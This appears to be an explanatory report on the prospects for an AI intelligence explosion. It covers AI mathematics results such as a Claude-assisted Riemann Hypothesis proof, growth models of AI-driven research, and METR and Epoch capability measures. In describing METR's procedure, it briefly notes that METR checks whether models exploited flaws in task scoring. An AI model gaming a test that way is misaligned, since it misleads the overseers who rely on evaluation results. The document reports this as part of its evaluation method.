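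Forethought is less confident about the period before the loop starts. Abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning still seem to generalize only a little beyond the training tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build practice data for nearly every part of an AI researcher's job, which could cause a significant delay. Forethought's analysis also sets aside the possibility that some software improvements work only when computing power grows too, which could stop the explosion altogether.

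### How wide the human range is

If self-training can pass the human level, it matters how long AI takes to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best one. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the argument that this takes little time. People differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between a person and a mouse, so an AI that has improved from a mouse's level to a person's should pass from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent almost at once.

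AI Impacts, a research group that compiles histories of technological progress, looked at how long the crossing took in practice. Its 2020 series, which includes *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, gives roughly these figures:

| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | 49 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 |
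| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | 21 |
| ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the short-range argument. For decades, chess programs were better than most people and worse than the champions. The ImageNet figure is less impressive than it looks, because the "trained person" was a researcher who had practised on the test, not someone who had spent a lifetime competing.

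The time a crossing takes depends on the width of the range and the speed of progress through it. A chess novice might rate 1,000 on the Elo scale and a world champion about 2,850. Programs took 49 years to cover those 1,850 points, an average of about 38 a year. In Go, by DeepMind's own ratings, the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was about 600 points stronger than the one that had beaten the European champion five months earlier. At the chess pace, that gain would take almost 16 years. Progress in Go sped up because DeepMind brought a better method, a large team and far more computing power to a game on which small groups had worked for years, not because the human range had become narrower.

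AlphaGo Zero's rise took only 36 hours, which was possible only because researchers had spent decades developing the methods behind it. For a field as a whole, most of the crossing time is spent by people looking for better methods. An AI that could do that research might shorten the crossing even in fields where progress has been slow.

The crossing could also be fast because language models are general-purpose. The chess programs of the 1970s improved only when somebody worked on chess. Language models may get better at law or chemistry when their developers train a larger model for other purposes, and they may then enter the human range in many fields at once, already improving quickly.

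### Mathematics as the test case

In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of MATH, a set of school competition problems. Research mathematics still looked far off in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had just launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems with answers that software can check. The best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

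The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original set had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 40% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a score of 5% would mean the model solved only about 8% of the valid ones.

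Once models had solved nearly everything on the benchmarks, developers turned to problems nobody had solved. In December 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had settled an open problem without human help (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September.

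On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They form 372 families, each with a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

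That comes to fewer than one published family for every ten problems, so there were many problems that the model could not solve or whose solutions OpenAI did not think worth publishing. By 7 October OpenAI had also withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Human experts, who have a long queue, still have to check the others. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

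One of the manuscripts dealt with the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have two coordinates. Its important zeros, the points where it equals zero, all lie in a strip where the first coordinate is between 0 and 1. According to the hypothesis, they all lie on the line where that coordinate is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a margin at the edge of the strip that narrowed further up. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* describes a claimed result from OpenAI's model, a margin of constant width with no zeros beyond 7/8 at any height. Proving the full hypothesis would require lowering that figure to 1/2.

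### The Riemann Hypothesis proof and its standing

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had done it. He released a short note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

Press reports over the next ten days disagreed about whether the proof was valid. An AFP report from the same day, carried by Gulf News as *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, called the claim unverified, which was correct at the time. On 30 November, TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* still told readers not to treat the solution as confirmed, although it mentioned that the proof had passed extensive automated checks.

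The best authority is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November. The people behind it maintain Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics on which Alpöge's code depends. They certify that the proof is correct, on four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
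2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The comparison in the third item guards against the kind of mismatch that Hansen's team found in the Navier–Stokes proof. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

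Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own log of the tests, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes. It also covers Alpöge's proof of a "generalised" hypothesis, which here means the same claim for one wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

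According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. The theorem has been proved, and its logic has been checked more rigorously than that of most published mathematics, but mathematicians still have to work out why it is true.

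They have had some help from shorter versions. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version the next day, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language, still with gaps. (Alpöge had mentioned a written proof of more than 250,000 pages. He later said that he was joking.)

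The speed surprised even people watching closely. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had produced a smaller result about the zeta function along the way. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins with OpenAI's October announcement and ends six weeks later, on 16 November, with the generalised hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for a proof 35 days before the news, and that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035 a week before it.

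Measured by the hardest problem it had solved, AI went in about five years from failing school competition questions to proving something no mathematician had managed to prove since 1859. Chess took ten times as long. This measure somewhat overstates AI's ability, because it counts the best result from a very large effort and because Alpöge was part of that effort. By his account, he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Mathematicians also do much that a proof checker can't assess, such as deciding which questions deserve years of work.

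### From proofs to other work

The results bear most directly on the worry about running out of human examples, because in a field with a reliable verifier, the supply of good examples no longer depends on what people can write. Alpöge's first version probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI, and the checkers accepted all of it. Anthropic could in principle train a later model on that code or, better, on the 76,000-line version with the unnecessary steps removed.

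The results are weaker evidence that self-training was the cause, because a proof shows what a model can do but not how much of that ability came from training on its own checked answers and how much from more pretraining, more expert data or more computing power when the model is used.

Commentators also disagree about how far the ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Researchers can, for example, measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power. But that test may take weeks on expensive chips, while checking a Lean proof takes minutes, and a method that does better in a small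 experiment may fail in a large one. AI research is therefore easier to check than running a company but much harder to check than mathematics.

Forethought distinguishes what a trained model can do from what its learning algorithm could learn, which people often confuse. A neural network that has learned chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can master both games. A model that proves theorems may be no good at planning weddings, but its training method might work for that too if developers had the right data. Forethought thinks they could get it. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI companies would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to produce learning algorithms as efficient as the human brain, and guesses that with them AI could learn most work in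 competitive industries within about a year.

Recordings of people at work show how people do the job now, so they are best suited to bringing a model up to the human level. Human experts sometimes surpass their teachers by learning from slow, unclear feedback, and a good enough learning algorithm might too. But a wedding planner gets that feedback only one wedding at a time. An AI learning to be far better than any planner would have to wait for real weddings or rely on a simulation that someone had checked against them.

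## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

Even when AI systems can run the research loop themselves, progress could slow, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, maintaining a steady rate of progress has taken more and more research. AI research speeds itself up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

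### The growth condition

Economists describe this contest with a formula adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is software efficiency. When *A* doubles, a company can get the same capability from half the computing power.
- *S* is research effort, the combined work of the researchers (human or AI) and the chips they use for experiments.
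- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort means progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do.
- *k* is a constant that sets the starting pace.

When people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, and doubling *A* doubles the research those chips can supply, then *S* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning that λ/β exceeds 1. For software on fixed hardware, this ratio determines whether the second of the four premises, that the loop does not fade, is true.

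### Three cases

The three cases below differ only in β. In each, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.6, so doubling the research effort speeds up progress by about 52%.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| How much harder each doubling makes the next | 23% | 41% | 68% |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
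| Length of the tenth doubling | About 8 weeks | About 6 months | About 2.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 4.7 years | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In the middle column, the AI systems do research 1.52 times as fast, but the problem is 1.41 times as hard, so the next doubling takes 1.41/1.52, or 0.93, times as long.

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 5.3 years in the first case and 14.9 years in the second. Physical limits rule that out. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, and every useful program needs some of them. If a piece of software already runs at half the chip's maximum performance, its efficiency can double only once. New models also take time to train and test. The acceleration in the first two cases must therefore end at some point, and we can't calculate from the formula how many doublings happen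 before then.

Acceleration may also shorten the timeline only modestly. At a steady pace of one doubling a year, a thousandfold gain takes ten years, compared with seven and a half in the second case. The starting pace can matter more than the ratio. If the first doubling took three months instead of a year, even the third case, in which progress keeps slowing, would produce a thousandfold gain in just over four years.

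### What past progress suggests about the ratio

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio can be estimated from history. When progress is steady, the growth in research effort just offsets the growing difficulty. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, λ/β is 1. If efficiency grows ninefold (two triplings) while effort triples, the ratio is 2.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) settle on a ratio of about 1. They assume that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, for example, was the lead author of a threefold estimate in 2024 and published a tenfold one in 2026. The table applies the assumption about effort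 to the efficiency estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collected.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining overall | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

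The top row implies a loop that fades quickly, and the bottom row implies a loop slightly stronger than the best of the three cases. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency is not, the ratio is below 1.

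Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies by researchers at Epoch AI and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, which found that past software progress would not have accelerated without further feedback loops. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. These findings show that β is above zero, but not whether it is above λ. The loop can accelerate as long as β does not exceed λ.

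If the ratio is high enough, AI progress could be fast. Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Davidson reaches superintelligence in around a year if software progress alone can sustain the explosion, but whether it can is the point in dispute.

### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

People often describe AI's help by how much more productive it makes researchers, but this number is always larger than how much it speeds up progress.

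If AI made every researcher at a company twice as productive, they would still share the same chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries have made up around a third of the cost of training a model. A company that divides its budget sensibly spends more on the inputs that matter more, so this share is also a rough measure of how much research effort depends on labour. Doubling the labour would then raise research effort, *S*, by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. With λ at 0.6, that makes progress only about 15% faster. Doubling the speed of progress would take 32 times as much labour.

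Measures of output track progress even less directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from a non-profit that tests AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. On the figures above, eight times the code would then mean twice the labour and 15% more progress.

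Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they call a much bigger deal than making staff 1.7 times as productive. In the simple model, staff that productive would speed up progress by 11%, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would take about 14 times as much labour. But the calculation leaves out other ways AI may help, such as choosing better experiments and so getting more out of each chip.

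### How strong the loop is now

The three cases assumed that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. That would be reasonable if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption with two measurements. In their version the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research;
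2. the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable;
3. the percentage rise in AI capability when software efficiency rises by 1%.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, or grow by roughly 15% per point. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

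The paper estimates the actual figure by comparing two dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

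Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough, and its result could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it measures labour, which rises by more than research effort does. But 9% is an average over more than a year, so it may understate the recent return. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to each point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

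The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he cites the same model and claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The shortfall is less than a factor of two by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Labour's share of research effort could explain most of the difference. If labour is a third of research effort, engineers who are four times as productive raise that effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per ECI point, and the loop is about five times too weak. If the engineers are only twice as productive, it is about eleven times too weak. Naam's range therefore looks reasonable for the average over this period, if AI helps mainly by adding labour. It is a less convincing guide to the next few points, for the same reason as the 9% figure. Naam grants that he could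 be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Both calculations also predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

### Chips for experiments

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need chips to test its ideas. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product.

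A fixed supply of experiments can make progress slow down instead of speeding up. In the most favourable of the three cases, β is 0.3. If AI labour accounts for a third of research effort in that case, doubling efficiency doubles AI labour but not the number of experiments, so *S* rises by only 26%. Each doubling then takes 1.07 times as long as the last, instead of 0.81 times.

This is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But that helps little if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the newest ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Information from inside AI companies might settle the question. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic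 that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Fixed hardware also rules out software improvements that work only when computing power grows. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast without them. That would halve the ratio λ/β, from 2 to 1 in the first case and from 1.2 to 0.6 in the second, and progress would no longer accelerate in either case. Cunningham and colleagues answer this in part by suggesting that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. An AI limited to a fixed number of chips could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

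In practice the number of chips isn't fixed. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better AI. This economic loop can support an acceleration that software alone could not, but it is slower because companies have to build data centres and find power for them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The loop also makes evidence from companies harder to interpret. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics of METR's study observe that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

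### Many copies working in parallel

Historical estimates of λ are based on human researchers and may not hold for AIs doing research. A company can run a huge number of copies of one model, but the copies have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more than people do. A thousand times as much research effort makes progress 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only four times as fast if λ is 0.2. With λ at 0.2, the loop fades even when β is 0.3.

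Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that λ is low in this sense. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve many problems sooner, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. A METR experiment supports the same conclusion. It used a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, then made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt. METR's estimate of the agents' progress comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on heavily, so it is weak evidence about problems that have received less attention.

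Research could also speed up because each AI researcher works faster, rather than because there are more of them. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted by Noahpinion, says that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. Since they also work nights and weekends, he estimates that each one produces roughly 50 times as much as a person per calendar week. Speed avoids much of the waste in parallel work, because a single fast researcher can take a long series of steps that each depend on the last. But it doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish. If a researcher thinks for an hour and then waits nine hours for a result, thinking ten times faster only shortens the cycle from 10 hours to 9.1.

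### Work that stays human

The same arithmetic applies to tasks that AI can't yet do. If people must still do a tenth of the work, in sequence with the rest, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its share instantly. Cunningham and colleagues give research taste as an example of an ability AI may lack.

Forethought dates the start of a software intelligence explosion to "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The company would still have both, and because people and AI are good at different things, Forethought guesses that together they might contribute ten times as much as the people alone. On this view, the speed-up becomes large while AI still has serious weaknesses, as long as people cover them. Further speed-up requires AI to improve at the tasks people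 still do.

If AI is better at some parts of AI research than others, progress could also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power, making the improvable part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50, and no further improvement to that part can bring it below 50. Observers would at first see rapid acceleration, but it would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other part.

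An acceleration could also be limited to the narrow skills that improve software, as Chalmers's argument allows. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all valuable work. But they allow that the narrow acceleration could cause the broad one, for instance if an AI working to raise benchmark scores discovers a way to learn from far fewer examples.

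### The time a training run takes

A new model can't do any research until developers have trained it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis published by Forethought, calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". It shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero. The three cases above had no generation time, because in the formula every gain in efficiency feeds back into research immediately.

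If a generation takes three months, the formula breaks down in the fastest case at the eighth doubling. Under the formula, that doubling takes less than three months, so the AI systems that are supposed to do the research for the ninth would still be in training. Growth could still be faster than exponential, though efficiency would not become infinite at any finite date. For example, if the first three-month generation doubles efficiency once, the second doubles it twice, the third three times, and so on, efficiency would double 36 times in two years. That would be a nearly 70-billion-fold gain, if physical limits allow it.

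Some improvements don't have to wait for a training run. If an AI finds a cheaper way to run an existing model, the company can run more AI researchers the same day. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop and show that it could make the whole system accelerate when the main loop alone would not. But this second loop mostly adds copies of the model without making it more capable, so its effect depends heavily on how well those copies work in parallel.

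## How fast capabilities are rising on public measures

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. In debates about whether this is happening, people mostly cite two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen quickly, but both rely largely on tasks that a computer can score. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that models do much worse on the work AI researchers give them.

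### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length because AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

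METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
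3. It gives each model six attempts at each task and looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, then

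success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

where *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. If *s* is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *s* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has about a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but the chance varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on an earlier estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer also can't lengthen the horizon by combining small jobs, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks.

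### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first five figures are the rounded ones in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks for that update, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the figure from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6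 months.

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. Published doubling times differ so much because they cover different periods. METR's original doubling time, for models from 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. In January 2026, METR calculated 89 days for models released since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months.

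These small differences add up quickly. The last column of the next table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) if each trend continued.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

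Part of the change in trend came from a change of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. These revisions made the trend line steeper, adding between one and two doublings to the measured growth over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both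 are tenfold gains. This probably strengthens the case that progress has sped up, because the slower progress from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range and the faster progress since then has been in the harder one.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, METR's longest task took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest ones. METR's confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR researcher David Rein warned, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

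The problem is worse because Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon was about twelve times its 80% horizon, which Todd puts at one hour. Raising the success rate on the longest tasks by ten percentage points therefore roughly doubles the horizon. If a test had only ten tasks of that length, solving one more would be enough to do this.

Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd had estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for that model from Anthropic's benchmark scores, but METR had no tasks long enough to check the estimate.

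The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because it falls at task lengths where METR has more tasks. Todd expected it to be about six hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports about four, a large rise from one hour but smaller than the scores had suggested.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. If every human time were off in the same direction by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every task's length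 by the same factor changes every model's horizon by the same factor. A bias that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. For example, the true trend could be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many tests (37 when Todd wrote in spring 2026). No model has scores on every test, and old models score near zero on tests that are still hard for new ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best predict the known scores. A model with scores on both an old test and a new one lets Epoch AI compare other models that have scores on either.

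Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out this kind of calculation for a separate index of mathematics questions. The predicted chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make them comparable with the ECI.

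The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026 fits that trend, at 17 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months, which matches the later readings of METR's trend. This match isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

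How fast progress looks also depends on the choice of scale. A gain of fifteen points a year sounds steady and an eightfold yearly rise in time horizon sounds explosive, but both describe the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. On a task such as a scientific breakthrough, going from no successes to a few could matter more than going from a few to many. Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures of intelligence applies here too, so a bend in a trend line is most convincing when it appears on several scales.

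### Whether growth has sped up

Epoch AI looked for such a bend in April 2026, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and a similar index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles at a constant rate appears as a straight line, which bends upward only if the doubling speeds up.

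The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. These ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The others were several gentler upward curves and a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models such as o1 and one for the rest.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more data point, and repeated. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. The main test was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether leaving out single models changed the curves' ranking.

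The study found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures. The pair of straight lines forecast best on those three, but several of the upward curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't give a precise growth rate. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

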